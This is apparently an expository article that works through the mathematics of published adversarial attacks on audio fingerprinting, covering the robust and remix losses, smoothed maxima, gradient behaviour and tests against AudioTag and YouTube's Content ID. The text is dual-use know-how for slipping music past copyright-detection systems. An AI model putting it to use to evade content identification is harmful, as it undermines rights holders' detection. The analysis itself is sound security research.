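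Neighbouring cells can make an attack on an image detector fail too, even when the attacker has full access to the detector. CenterNet finds objects from the high values in a heatmap, a grid of scores for where an object's centre might be. *Attacking Important Pixels for Anchor-free Detectors* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2023) first attacked only the cells that CenterNet had detected. CenterNet then assigned all those cells to wrong categories, but it still found the objects and its accuracy barely fell. In one case, a neighbouring cell became the new centre of a person. In another, CenterNet found separate centres in the top and bottom halves of the body.

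Nearly all the replacement cells had scored just below CenterNet's detection threshold, so Xie and colleagues set a lower threshold for choosing which cells to attack, to include the likely replacements from the start. The robust loss selects the extra cells by distance instead of by score. That suits song matching because a new peak well away from the old one doesn't match the stored fingerprint, whereas an object detector still succeeds if it finds only half of a person.

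### What a louder cell rules out

If peaks are defined over the same radius $w_1$, a peak can still lie within $w_2$ of the cell when the wide maximum is strictly larger than the narrow one. Saadatpanah and colleagues say that "we can be sure" there is no peak there in this case.

With $w_1=3$ and $w_2=1$ as before, suppose the value is 5 at bin −3, 3 at bin +1 and 1 everywhere else. Around bin 0, the wide maximum is 5 and the narrow maximum is 3, so the lead is 2 and the penalty with $c=1$ is zero. But bin +1 is still a peak, because its own window runs from bin −2 to bin +4, which excludes bin −3, and nothing in that window exceeds 3. The old peak has moved by just one bin, and the penalty is zero only because of the louder sound on the other side.

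A strict lead guarantees that bin 0 is no longer a peak, because its window contains the louder cell. The guarantee covers every cell in the narrow window only if the louder cell falls inside each of those cells' own windows.

Let the louder cell be at distance $|m|$ from the old peak, and consider any cell $k$ with $|k|\le w_2$. The distance between them is at most $|m|+w_2$. If

$$|m|\le w_1-w_2$$

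then that distance is at most $w_1$, so the louder cell lies in the peak-picking window of $k$, and $k$ cannot be a peak. The same argument works in two dimensions if distance means the larger of the offsets in time and frequency, as it does for square windows.

In the example, the louder cell has to be within two bins of the old peak but outside the narrow window, which leaves only bins −2 and +2. More generally, such a cell can exist only if $w_1$ is at least $2w_2+1$. The fourth row of the earlier table meets this condition and the fifth does not, though the fifth happens to contain no peak near bin 0 either.

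One could build the condition into the loss by reducing the wide window to $w_1-w_2$ while still picking peaks with $w_1$. Every old peak would still start with the full penalty, but the optimiser would have fewer places to put a new one. On a two-dimensional grid with $w_1=3$ and $w_2=1$, 40 cells lie inside the wide window and outside the narrow one, and only 16 satisfy the condition. Each of the other 24 leaves at least one nearby cell where a peak could survive. Whether one survives depends on the music, so we can't infer from the flaw in the claim how often the attack fails.

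The published loss can also penalise a location that no longer has a peak nearby. If bin +4 holds 5, bin +1 holds 3 and every other bin holds 1, both maxima around bin 0 are 3, so the penalty is the full 1. But no peak lies within one bin of bin 0, because the cell at +1 has a louder one three bins away, and the cells at 0 and −1 have a louder one at +1. Widening the window to $w_1+w_2$ would remove this error, since any louder cell that prevents a nearby peak must lie within that distance, but it would make the first error more common. A lead measured over $w_1-w_2$ is sufficient to rule out a nearby peak, and a lead over $w_1+w_2$ is necessary. The published formula uses $w_1$, which is halfway between the two.

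This analysis assumes that $w_1$ is a radius, as in the formula. The accompanying text calls it a width, the same one used to generate the fingerprint. If the pooling layer that picks peaks were three cells wide in total, a peak would only have to be as loud as its immediate neighbours, while the loss would cover three cells on either side. The loss could then reach zero while the old peak remained. For example, with 5 at bin −3, 3 at bin 0 and 1 elsewhere, the lead is 2 but bin 0 is still a peak. The radius reading is more charitable because zero loss then at least guarantees that the old cell is no longer a peak.

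Peak windows need not be square. One illustration in the AudioLabs notebook, for example, uses a window that reaches 11 bins in frequency but only 3 frames in time. The condition then applies to each direction separately. If the narrow window reached one cell in each direction, the louder cell would have to be within 10 bins and 2 frames of the old peak. A louder cell three frames after the old peak could leave a peak one frame before the old position.

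### Tolerance to a different grid

The margin and the narrow window protect against different mismatches between the surrogate and the target. The margin helps when the target measures slightly different magnitudes. Suppose each cell's magnitude differs between the two systems by at most $e$. The new loudest cell can lose $e$ and the next loudest can gain $e$, so the lead shrinks by at most $2e$. With a lead of $c$, the new peak therefore stays in place if $e$ is smaller than $c/2$. After the one-bin shift, the values were 4.4 and 4.6, a lead of only 0.2, so an error of just over 0.1 in each cell could put the peak back where it started.

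The width of the narrow window matters when the target has larger cells. The new loudest cell must be at least $w_2+1$ cells from the old peak. If the target's frequency bins are $r$ times as wide as the surrogate's, and the old peak falls at a random place within one of them, a move of $w_2+1$ bins crosses a boundary with a probability of about

$$\min\left(1,\frac{w_2+1}{r}\right)$$

In the earlier comparison with audfprint, the surrogate used frames of 4,096 samples and the target used frames of 512, so $r$ is 8. A narrow window that reaches one bin forces a crossing about a quarter of the time, one that reaches three bins half the time, and one that reaches seven every time. These figures are for peaks that move the minimum distance in frequency alone, but peaks may move further or move in time instead.

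An attack must move peaks even further to evade a matcher that accepts near misses. AudioLabs tests a tolerance of three bins and two frames as well as its one-cell tolerance. Some of the peaks that have moved just outside a narrow window would still match under the looser rule.

But the attacker can't widen the narrow window indefinitely. A guarantee on the surrogate requires $w_1$ to be more than twice $w_2$, and a larger $w_1$ means fewer peaks. Any peak that the target stores but the surrogate didn't pick is missing from the sum, so the loss does nothing to move it.

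Even a peak that has moved two bins may not move on a coarser grid. We can combine the bins of the earlier example in pairs, again adding magnitudes and ignoring phase, in two ways, depending on where the target's boundaries fall. The last row is for an attack with a margin of 3, where the seven magnitudes before pairing are 1, 1, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 4.5 and 1.

| | Bins −2, −1 | Bins 0, +1 | Bins +2, +3 | Bins −3, −2 | Bins −1, 0 | Bins +1, +2 |
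|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Moved two bins, lead of 1 | 3 | 5 | 4.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Moved two bins, lead of 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 5.5 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

A lead of 1 moves the target's peak with the second pairing but not with the first, where bins 0 and +1 add up to slightly more than bins +2 and +3. A lead of 3 moves it with both pairings. A larger margin therefore gives some protection against unfamiliar bin boundaries as well as against errors in magnitude.

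A less reliable way to satisfy the loss is to leave the old peak unchanged and make a nearby cell louder. If bin +3 is raised from its original value of 1 to 6, the wide maximum becomes 6, the narrow maximum is 5, and the penalty is zero. The surrogate no longer detects the old peak because a louder cell lies within three bins. But a target that compares each cell only with those up to two bins away would find both the new peak and the old one in its original place, so the match would lose no peaks.

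Saadatpanah and colleagues report that examples made with the robust loss alone work by removing identifiable frequencies from the song, which suggests that adding louder peaks nearby was not the main method. Duan, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *Perception-Aware Attack*, plotted the spectrum of one such example, two seconds of "Boom Boom Pow", and found that the perturbation had suppressed a note's third harmonic. Lowering the old peak is safer for the attacker than adding a louder one nearby, because its effect depends less on the target's choice of window.

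The loss also measures positions from the start of the recording, whereas a matcher like Wang's compares the timing between peaks. Delaying the whole song by $w_2+1$ frames would move every peak out of its old neighbourhood and could lower the loss a lot, but the song would still match perfectly because the time between its peaks would not change. The budget rules out this solution, because the perturbation needed to turn the song into its delayed copy would typically be about twice as powerful as the song. Still, a low robust loss is only indirect evidence that the later stages of a matcher will fail.

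Research on image classifiers supports the general idea that a larger lead on the surrogate helps on other models. *Logit Margin Matters* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) studied targeted attacks and tracked the margin between the chosen label's score and the other labels' scores. With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, the margin grew quickly and then levelled off at about 10. Further steps barely improved transfer from the network ResNet-50 to another, VGG-16. Attacks transferred much better with a loss that simply kept raising the chosen label's score.

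The margin levels off because the gradient of cross-entropy depends on the probabilities of the wrong labels. With two labels, a lead of $g$ leaves the wrong one with a probability of

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{g}}$$

At $g=6$ this is only 0.25%, so little gradient is left. Weng and colleagues kept the margin growing by dividing all the scores by a constant, such as 5 or 20, before computing the probabilities.

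The ReLU in the robust loss stops the growth even more abruptly, since its gradient is zero once the lead reaches $c$. By analogy with image classifiers, a small $c$ might limit transfer. But a classifier makes one decision about an image, while a song has many peaks that share one perturbation budget. Letting every lead grow without limit would favour easily moved peaks over those that still have to be moved, so a cutoff makes more sense here, though results on image classifiers can't show how large it should be.

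### The cost in loudness

Moving a peak further, and giving it a lead, requires larger changes to the spectrogram. Let $h$ be the height of the old peak and $v$ the original value of the cell that is to replace it. Suppose the attacker raises the new cell by $d$ and lowers the old one by $d$, along with any others in the narrow window that would get in the way. The new cell leads by $c$ when

$$(v+d)-(h-d)\ge c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad d\ge\frac{h-v+c}{2}$$

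In the example, moving the peak to bin +2 with a lead of 1 requires changes of 2.5, about five times as much as the one-bin shift. With a lead of 3, the required changes rise to 3.5. Most of the increase over the one-bin shift comes from the distance, because the cell two bins away starts at only 1.

The change required varies greatly from peak to peak. If another note already produces a value of 4.5 two or three bins away, a change of only 0.75 is enough for a lead of 1. One new peak can also bring the penalties for two old peaks to zero. With $w_1=3$, this happens when the old peaks are four bins apart and a cell halfway between them is made sufficiently loud. An attacker can't set each cell of a real spectrogram separately, so these figures indicate how the required change grows but don't predict the size of the perturbation in the waveform.

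Saadatpanah and colleagues describe the perturbations in their attacks on commercial services as audible but significantly smaller than a random baseline. When Duan and colleagues ran the published code, listeners rated the resulting classical clips as noticeably noisy.

The robust loss may not account for all of this extra sound. According to the University of Maryland page on the attacks, larger perturbations were needed because the surrogate is probably quite unlike the commercial systems. Saadatpanah and colleagues don't publish their values for $w_1$, $w_2$ or $c$, or compare attacks with different margins. Their results therefore can't separate the effect of moving peaks further from the effect of allowing a louder perturbation.

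### Pulling peaks towards a second song

Because removing frequencies can sound unnatural, Saadatpanah and colleagues also tried adding sound that resembles other music. Peaks roughly survive when two recordings are mixed, so a perturbation that contains something like a second song can bring some of that song's peaks with it. They call the results remix examples. To encourage them, they swapped the two maxima in the robust loss, giving equation 7:

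$$J_{\mathrm{remix}}(x,y)=\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}\big(c-(N_i-W_i)\big)\,\psi(i;y)$$

Here $y$ is the second song, so the sum runs over that song's peaks, and $W_i$ and $N_i$ are the two maxima around each of them in the altered recording. The attacker minimises both losses together, as in equation 8, with the usual limit on the size of the perturbation:

$$\min_\delta\;J(x+\delta,x)+\lambda\,J_{\mathrm{remix}}(x+\delta,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$$

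The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second song. The $p$ in the limit determines how size is measured, for example as the largest change to any sample.

The ReLU has no effect in the remix loss. The narrow maximum can't exceed the wide one, as a footnote to the robust loss in the same paper points out, so the difference inside the inner brackets is never positive. Subtracting it from $c$ gives at least $c$, and the ReLU never reaches zero. If $P_y$ is the number of peaks in the second song, the formula reduces to

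$$J_{\mathrm{remix}}(x,y)=cP_y+\sum_i (W_i-N_i)\,\psi(i;y)$$

The first term is a constant, so $c$ doesn't affect the perturbation either. The rest of the loss is the sum of the leads that sounds outside the narrow windows have over those inside. Each lead adds to the loss in proportion to its size, without an upper limit.

Suppose the second song has a peak at bin 0, while the recording has a value of 5 at bin +3 and nothing above 2 within one bin of bin 0. With $c=1$, the remix loss for that peak is 4. Raising bin 0 to 4 lowers it to 2, and raising it to 5 lowers it to 1, the minimum. There is no reward for going further, so the new peak may end up merely tied with its rival, and a slight change in the grid could undo it. The robust loss gives the attack a margin when it removes the old song's peaks, but the remix loss gives none when it installs the new ones. (These results hold for exact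 maxima. A smoothed maximum can come out lower over the wide window than over the narrow one, because it averages in more quiet cells.)

A version with a working margin would compare the narrow maximum with the loudest cell outside the narrow window. The difference could then be positive, and the penalty would disappear once it reached $c$. The comparison would have to extend to $w_1+w_2$ to guarantee a peak on the surrogate. Otherwise a louder sound just beyond the wide window could still prevent one, as in the earlier example with 5 at bin +4 and 3 at bin +1.

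The same change often satisfies both parts of the combined objective. For example, if the original song has a peak at bin 0 and the second song has one at bin +2, making bin +2 the loudest by a lead of 1 satisfies both.

They conflict when the two songs have a peak in the same cell. The robust loss then calls for a lead of $c$ somewhere else, while the remix loss calls for none. If the lead is $G$, and is no larger than $c$, that cell contributes

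$$(c-G)+\lambda(c+G)=(1+\lambda)c+(\lambda-1)G$$

When $\lambda$ is below 1, the total is smallest at $G=c$, so the attack moves the shared peak away. When $\lambda$ is above 1, the total is smallest at $G=0$, and the peak stays where it is. When $\lambda$ is exactly 1, the total is the same for every lead up to $c$. Saadatpanah and colleagues don't say which value of $\lambda$ they used.

They say remix perturbations sound more natural but may have to be larger, because the objective has an additional term. The purpose is still to keep the original song from being recognised. Making a matcher report the second song would be a harder, targeted attack, and the remix loss is poorly suited to it because it only brings peaks to within $w_2$ cells of the second song's peaks. A matcher that looks up exact hashes, such as audfprint, could miss many of them.

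## Making peak constraints differentiable

Whether a spectrogram cell is a peak is a yes-or-no matter. The peak map amounts to a step function, which returns 1 when its input is zero or more and 0 when it is negative:

$$\psi(i;x)=\mathrm{step}\big(\phi(i;x)-\mathrm{maxpool}(\phi(x))_i\big)$$

The step function's input is zero at a peak and negative everywhere else. Blondel and Roulet (2024) explain in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* that a step function has zero derivative everywhere except at its jump, which makes it hard to use with backpropagation.

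Saadatpanah and colleagues designed both of their losses not to need this derivative. In the overlap loss, the peak maps act as a fixed mask at each step, so the gradient lowers the shared peaks but never raises a neighbour, although raising one would bring the loss to zero sooner.

The robust loss depends on the difference between two maxima. A maximum has a usable derivative, which is 1 for the loudest cell and 0 for the rest. But at the start, the old peak is the loudest cell in both windows, so the two derivatives cancel and the loss is flat.

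### The smoothed maximum

The smoothed maximum that Saadatpanah and colleagues used instead has the formula

$$S_\alpha(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\frac{\sum_i x_i e^{\alpha x_i}}{\sum_i e^{\alpha x_i}}$$

Louder cells get larger weights. At $\alpha=0$ all weights are equal and the result is the plain average. As $\alpha$ grows, the loudest cell gets nearly all the weight and the result approaches the true maximum.

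Suppose the narrow window holds 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5. At $\alpha=1$ the weights are in the ratio 1.65 to 2.72 to 1.65, so

$$S_1=\frac{0.5(1.65)+1.0(2.72)+0.5(1.65)}{1.65+2.72+1.65}\approx0.73$$

At $\alpha=10$ the result is 0.99. If the wide window adds four cells of 0.1, the true maximum stays at 1 and $S_{10}$ at 0.99, but $S_1$ falls to 0.46. With $\alpha=1$, the value used in all the published experiments, the wide window can therefore score below the narrow one, which is impossible for exact maxima. The penalty for this peak is $c+0.27$, which exceeds the supposed upper limit of $c$.

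Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020), in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, use the same average to plan the behaviour of control systems. They prove that it never exceeds the true maximum and falls short of it by at most

$$\frac{a_1-a_m}{1+e^{\alpha(a_1-a_2)}/(m-1)}$$

where $a_1$ is the largest of $m$ values, $a_2$ the second largest and $a_m$ the smallest. The possible error grows with the number of cells and shrinks as the loudest cell's lead over the next one grows.

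Windows on a real spectrogram have two dimensions and many more cells. With $w_1=3$ and $w_2=1$, the wide window has 49 cells and the narrow one 9. For a lone peak of 1 surrounded by silence, $S_1$ is 0.25 in the narrow window and only 0.05 in the wide one. McFee, Salamon and Bello (2018) had the same problem in *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection*, with networks that score every moment of a recording for a sound such as a siren and then pool the scores into one. They showed that, for scores between 0 and 1, $S_1$ gets closer to a plain average as the number of scores grows, so they learned $\alpha$ during training.

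### When a sharper maximum pushes the wrong way

A larger $\alpha$ reduces the bias, but it can also reverse the gradient. Let $p_i$ be the weight of cell $i$, as a share of the total. Gilpin and colleagues give the derivative as

$$\frac{\partial S_\alpha}{\partial x_i}=p_i\,\big[1+\alpha(x_i-S_\alpha)\big]$$

The bracket is negative for any cell more than $1/\alpha$ below the smoothed maximum $S_\alpha$. Raising such a cell lowers $S_\alpha$ because it shifts weight away from louder cells.

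The attack lowers the loss by increasing the wide value minus the narrow one. In the seven-cell example, the derivatives of that difference are:

| | Old peak (1.0) | Each neighbour (0.5) | Each outer cell (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact maxima | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $\alpha=1$ | −0.175 | −0.048 | +0.068 |
| $\alpha=10$ | +0.0038 | +0.00004 | −0.0010 |

At $\alpha=1$ the gradient lowers the old peak and its neighbours and raises the outer cells, as intended. At $\alpha=10$ every sign reverses, so following the gradient would strengthen the peak and quieten its surroundings. The sign for the outer cells changes at about $\alpha=2$. The tiny gradients at $\alpha=10$ can still do harm, because the optimiser that Saadatpanah and colleagues used rescales weak gradients.

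The spectrogram's scale matters just as much as $\alpha$. For any positive $k$,

$$S_\alpha(kx_1,\dots,kx_n)=k\,S_{k\alpha}(x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

Multiplying every magnitude by ten has the same effect on the gradient as multiplying $\alpha$ by ten. If all magnitudes lie between 0 and 1, no cell can be more than 1 below the smoothed maximum, so at $\alpha=1$ the derivative of $S_\alpha$ is never negative. *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (Wang, Li and Metze, 2018) makes this point about scores in sound event detection.

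Saadatpanah and colleagues don't give the scale of their spectrogram. Their formula for the Fourier layer has no scaling factor. With frames of 4,096 samples, a tone of amplitude 0.01 would produce a magnitude of about 20. At that scale $\alpha=1$ is already sharp, and the gradient for an isolated peak would point the wrong way. The attack's success suggests that their magnitudes were smaller or that enough peaks had another strong value nearby, but it isn't enough to determine which.

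Even with small magnitudes, a smoothed loss of zero doesn't prove that a peak has moved. If the narrow window holds 0.1, 1.0 and 0.1, and the four outer cells each hold 0.9, then at $\alpha=1$ the narrow value is 0.60 and the wide value is 0.80. With a margin of 0.2 the penalty is zero, but the old peak is still the loudest cell. Only the exact peak map of the finished recording shows whether the attack has worked on the surrogate.

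A compromise is to change $\alpha$ during the attack. *STLCG++* (2025), which covers smooth maxima for control, describes starting with a soft version and sharpening it towards the end as common practice in deep learning. A low $\alpha$ would then start changing the outer cells, and a high one would measure the lead accurately once one of them had become the maximum. Saadatpanah and colleagues kept $\alpha$ constant. Some compromise is unavoidable. *Optimal Approximation -- Smoothness Tradeoffs for Soft-Max Functions* (2020) proves, for several ways of measuring distance, that reducing the error $\delta$ of a soft maximum makes it steeper at least in proportion to $1/\delta$.

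### Log-sum-exp

The other common smooth maximum is log-sum-exp:

$$L_\beta(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_i e^{\beta x_i}$$

It errs in the opposite direction. Blondel and Roulet give its range as between the true maximum and $\log(n)/\beta$ above it. Welikala, Lin and Antsaklis (2023), in *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic*, prove a tighter limit on the excess:

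$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1+(m-1)e^{-\beta(a_1-a_2)}\big)$$

For the seven-cell window at $\beta=10$, the general limit is 0.19 and the tighter one 0.004.

Log-sum-exp always scores a wide window higher than a narrow one because the wide window adds more positive terms to the sum. At $\beta=1$, the example gives 1.79 for the narrow window and 2.35 for the wide one. This bias of 0.55 exists before the attack changes anything, so the margin has to be larger than that. Otherwise, the loss would start at zero and the attack would stop immediately.

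The advantage is in the gradient. The derivative of log-sum-exp with respect to each cell is simply its weight $p_i$, which is always positive. Write $\Sigma_W$ and $\Sigma_N$ for the sums of exponentials over the wide and narrow windows. The derivative of the wide value minus the narrow one is then

$$\frac{e^{\beta x_i}}{\Sigma_W}\ \text{for an outer cell},\qquad e^{\beta x_i}\left(\frac{1}{\Sigma_W}-\frac{1}{\Sigma_N}\right)\ \text{for an inner one}$$

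Since $\Sigma_W$ is larger than $\Sigma_N$, the first expression is always positive and the second always negative. So the gradient raises cells outside the narrow window and lowers those inside it at any $\beta$ and any scale. In the example, however, the gradient at $\beta=10$ is no stronger than that of $S_{10}$.

*An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2016) proposes mellowmax, a variant that divides the sum by $n$ before taking the logarithm. This lowers the values to 0.70 and 0.40 but does not change the gradient. In the robust loss, switching from log-sum-exp to mellowmax would have the same effect as increasing the margin by $\log(n_W/n_N)/\beta$, where $n_W$ and $n_N$ are the numbers of cells in the two windows.

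Asadi and Littman wanted to replace the weighted average $S_\alpha$ because it can amplify differences. If two lists of values differ by at most $d$ in any position, their weighted averages can differ by more than $d$. In a small decision problem, this kept a learning algorithm from settling on stable values. An attack on a fixed matcher needn't fail this way, because it doesn't repeatedly feed its estimates back into the average as that algorithm did. But the amplification comes from the same negative derivatives that reverse the gradient in the robust loss.

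Gilpin and colleagues use the weighted average for maxima and log-sum-exp for minima. Both underestimate the true value, so a plan that still gets a positive score is certain to meet its specification. The equivalent for moving peaks would be to use the weighted average in the wide window, where it can't be too high, and log-sum-exp in the narrow one, where it can't be too low. The smoothed lead would then never exceed the true one, so a loss of zero would guarantee a true lead of at least $c$. The outer cells could still get a gradient of the wrong sign from the weighted average.

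### Keeping the step and changing its derivative

One can also keep the peak map and substitute a more useful derivative for the step's. *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (2026), a pair of software libraries, replaces the step with an S-shaped curve, $1/(1+e^{-u/\tau})$, which climbs from nearly 0 to nearly 1 over a range of about $10\tau$. The straight-through estimator uses the exact step to compute the loss, but computes the gradient as if the step simply passed its input on unchanged. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) calls this "clearly a biased estimator". Its sign is right for a single layer of neurons, but there is no such guarantee with more layers. (Some researchers use the same name for an estimator designed for neurons that fire at random, as *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks*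 (2025) points out. The peak map involves no randomness.)

Neither the S-curve nor the straight-through rule is enough for a count of shared peaks. The step's input is the cell's magnitude minus the maximum of its window. At a peak the two are equal, and they stay equal when the peak gets slightly quieter. The difference therefore stays at zero, and both substitutes pass on a zero gradient.

Leaving the centre cell out of the window would solve this. The input would then be the peak's lead over its loudest neighbour, and the gradient would lower the peak and raise that neighbour. But the neighbour may well be in the next bin, which would bring back the one-bin shift. Comparing the peak only with cells outside the narrow window would avoid the shift and give a loss much like the robust loss.

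The theory of straight-through gradients provides little support for such an attack. *Beyond Discreteness* (2025) proves that training converges for a two-layer network with Gaussian inputs, but its experiments show that the guarantee fails for a broader class of inputs. Ying (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks*, shows that in one special case the method is identical to ordinary descent on a convex loss, where every local minimum is global. Both results concern training a network's weights, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the input.

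### The smoothing layer

A gradient for spectrogram cells still has to become a gradient for the waveform. If a cell in frequency bin $k$ has phase $\theta$, the derivative of its magnitude with respect to sample $n$ of the frame is

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi kn}{N}+\theta\right)$$

This is a tone at the cell's frequency, in phase with the sound already there. Adding some of this tone raises the cell's value, and subtracting some lowers it. The full gradient is a sum of such tones, which makes the effect of the Hann layer at the front of the surrogate easy to see.

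Take a filter width of 4. The formula gives weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, with zeros at the ends. A perturbation that alternates between $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ from one sample to the next comes out as

$$-\tfrac14\varepsilon+\tfrac12\varepsilon-\tfrac14\varepsilon=0$$

while a slowly changing one passes through almost intact. At 16,000 samples a second, the alternating signal is a tone of 8,000 Hz. A 4,000 Hz tone comes out at half its strength. More generally, the filter halves a tone whose frequency is the sampling rate divided by the filter width, and removes one at twice that frequency.

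Backpropagation sends the gradient through the same filter in reverse. Because the filter is symmetrical, it weakens each frequency in the gradient by the same factor as in the sound. At 4,000 Hz, the filter halves the gradient, then halves the effect of the resulting waveform change on the spectrogram. A plain gradient step therefore has a quarter of the effect it would have without the layer at 4,000 Hz, and no effect at 8,000 Hz.

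The layer should help attacks transfer because many matchers discard high frequencies. Chromaprint and audfprint both work at 11,025 samples a second, so they keep nothing above about 5,500 Hz. Without the layer, an attack on a surrogate with a higher sampling rate could lower the loss by changing frequencies that these programs discard. Saadatpanah and colleagues write that the layer prevents perturbations that don't transfer well, but they report no comparison with a surrogate that lacks it.

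The layer limits what can affect the loss, but it doesn't directly limit the perturbation. The optimiser adjusts the step for each sample separately, and clipping flattens the tops of waves. Both make smooth tones squarer, which adds harmonics at three and five times the original frequency. If the filter removes these harmonics, they don't affect the loss, so optimisation leaves them in the file, where a listener might hear them. An attacker could keep them out by filtering the perturbation itself. This would never break the budget, because the filter's weights are positive and add up to one, so each output is an average that can't exceed the largest input.

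### One step of the attack

Before the first step, the program stores the peak map of the original song. Then it repeats four operations:

1. It adds the current perturbation to the song, runs the sum through the smoothing and Fourier layers, and computes the two smoothed maxima around every old peak.
2. It adds up the penalties and uses backpropagation to find the derivative of the total with respect to each sample.
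3. It updates the perturbation with Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent.
4. It clips every sample of the perturbation to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $+\varepsilon$.

Adam keeps a running average $\hat m$ of each sample's gradient and another, $\hat v$, of the gradient's square. The last two operations are

$$\tilde\delta=\delta_t-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\xi},\qquad \delta_{t+1}=\min\big(\varepsilon,\max(-\varepsilon,\tilde\delta)\big)$$

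where $\eta$ sets the size of the step and $\xi$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. On the first step $\hat m$ equals the gradient and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ its absolute value, so practically every sample moves by $\eta$, however weak its gradient. After that, samples whose gradients keep changing sign move less than those with a steady direction.

Clipping projects a perturbation that exceeds the budget onto the nearest one that doesn't. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, a sample at 0.013 is reduced to 0.01, and one at 0.004 is unchanged. Each sample can be clipped separately because the budget limits each one separately. If the budget limited total energy instead, the projection would scale down the whole perturbation by a common factor. Either projection can undo some of the progress from Adam's latest update, so the loss may not fall at every step.

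### Limits, penalties and layers

The attack therefore treats the budget as a hard limit, applies the margin $c$ through a penalty, and uses the smoothing layer to build a restriction into the model.

A hard limit holds exactly after every step and needs no weight to balance it against other aims, but it doesn't favor a perturbation that uses half the budget over one that uses all of it. It is also practical only where projection is easy. Clipping samples is trivial, but no simple formula gives the nearest waveform without spectrogram peaks in certain places, because each sample affects many cells in several overlapping frames.

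The condition on peaks takes the form of a penalty, which can be anything with a usable gradient. However, the attack may end with some penalties still above zero. If the perturbation budget is too small to move every peak, clipping still enforces the budget and some of the original peaks remain. Penalties also have to be on a common scale. In the remix attack, for example, the attacker has to choose the second song's weight $\lambda$ by hand.

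Limits can also become part of the objective. Welikala and colleagues study control problems in which a program chooses a sequence of commands for a system, and the commands must stay within a set size. They rewrite that limit as another requirement in the score that the program maximises. They also mention a version that subtracts a multiple of the commands' energy. Applied to music, the same approach would replace the fixed limit on the perturbation with a loudness penalty. The penalty would favour quieter perturbations, but their final size would vary from song to song and depend on the penalty's weight.

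The same control problems also include a built-in constraint. The laws of motion determine the system's path once the commands are known, so the program optimises only the commands and computes the path from them. Every candidate therefore obeys the laws of motion without a penalty or projection. Filtering the perturbation would likewise make every candidate smooth. The Hann layer gives a weaker guarantee because it filters only the surrogate's input, not the file itself.

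## Tests on commercial and open fingerprinting systems

Saadatpanah and colleagues ran their main test of the robust loss on AudioTag and YouTube's Content ID, two services whose matching algorithms are secret. AudioTag identifies songs from short uploaded clips, using a database of millions of songs, and advertises that it can handle noise, distortion and even changes of speed. The researchers took 30-second excerpts, computed perturbations on their own surrogate model, and uploaded the results. They notified the affected companies before publishing.

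### AudioTag and Content ID

The work exists in two versions. The preprint that Saadatpanah and colleagues released in 2019 covers two songs, Stevie Wonder's "Signed, Sealed, Delivered" and Kesha's "Tik Tok". The version from the 2020 ICML machine learning conference covers a set of Billboard hits from the previous ten years, without saying how many. Both give the same perturbation sizes, on a scale where the recording's samples run from 0 to 1:

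| Perturbation | AudioTag, largest change | AudioTag, $\ell_2$ | Content ID, largest change | Content ID, $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust loss | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Robust and remix losses | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Random noise | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

At these sizes the attack fooled AudioTag on 90% of the hits and Content ID on 67%. According to the conference version, the YouTube test used the same settings as the earlier experiments, so the 67% is probably a fairer figure than one from settings tuned on the hits themselves.

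The noise row is less certain because its numbers also match the preprint's, and the conference version doesn't give the share of hits on which random noise succeeded. The comparison with noise may therefore be based on two songs.

The noise figures do help with the $\ell_2$ column, which made sense earlier only as a root-mean-square (rms) average. If each noise sample is equally likely to fall anywhere between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$, its rms value is $\varepsilon/\sqrt3$. For an $\varepsilon$ of 0.32 that gives 0.185, and the reported figure is 0.19. (The fit for AudioTag is looser, 0.069 against 0.06.)

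A rough estimate of loudness follows from assuming that the music's rms level is a quarter of its peak, which is plausible for a pop recording. On a scale from 0 to 1, the music can swing 0.5 either way, so its rms level is 0.125. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is then about 16 dB for the attack on AudioTag and about 5 dB for the attack on Content ID, where the perturbation has almost a third of the music's power. The random noise that evaded Content ID has an SNR of about −4 dB, so it is louder than the song. If the scale ran from −1 to 1 instead, all of these SNRs would be 6 dB higher.

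The estimates fit the descriptions by Saadatpanah and colleagues, who call the perturbations for AudioTag not easily noticeable and those for Content ID "quite noticeable", although people could still recognise the songs immediately. They report no listening test.

### What the noise baseline can show

To evade AudioTag, random noise needed a maximum sample change four times the attack's, and to evade Content ID it needed 3.2 times. Measured by rms level, the factors fall to 3 and 2.7 because the attack's rms level is a larger fraction of its maximum change. On Content ID that fraction is 0.7, compared with 0.58 for uniform noise. Even so, noise at 2.7 times the rms level has about seven times the power, so loudness alone cannot explain the attack's evasion.

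Most of the gap between AudioTag and Content ID looks like a general difference in tolerance to added sound. Saadatpanah and colleagues suspected that AudioTag's design is close to the surrogate because the attack fooled it so easily, but AudioTag was also easier to fool with random noise, which has nothing to do with the surrogate. Content ID required 2.7 times as much random noise as AudioTag and 3.3 times the attack budget. These ratios equal 8.5 and 10.5 dB, so the general difference in tolerance seems to account for about four-fifths of the gap. Only the remaining 2 dB or so could reflect similarity to the surrogate.

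That remainder could be too high or too low. The attack fooled fewer songs on Content ID, so matching AudioTag's 90% success rate there would have required a larger perturbation and widened the gap. The noise figures, however, do not include success rates.

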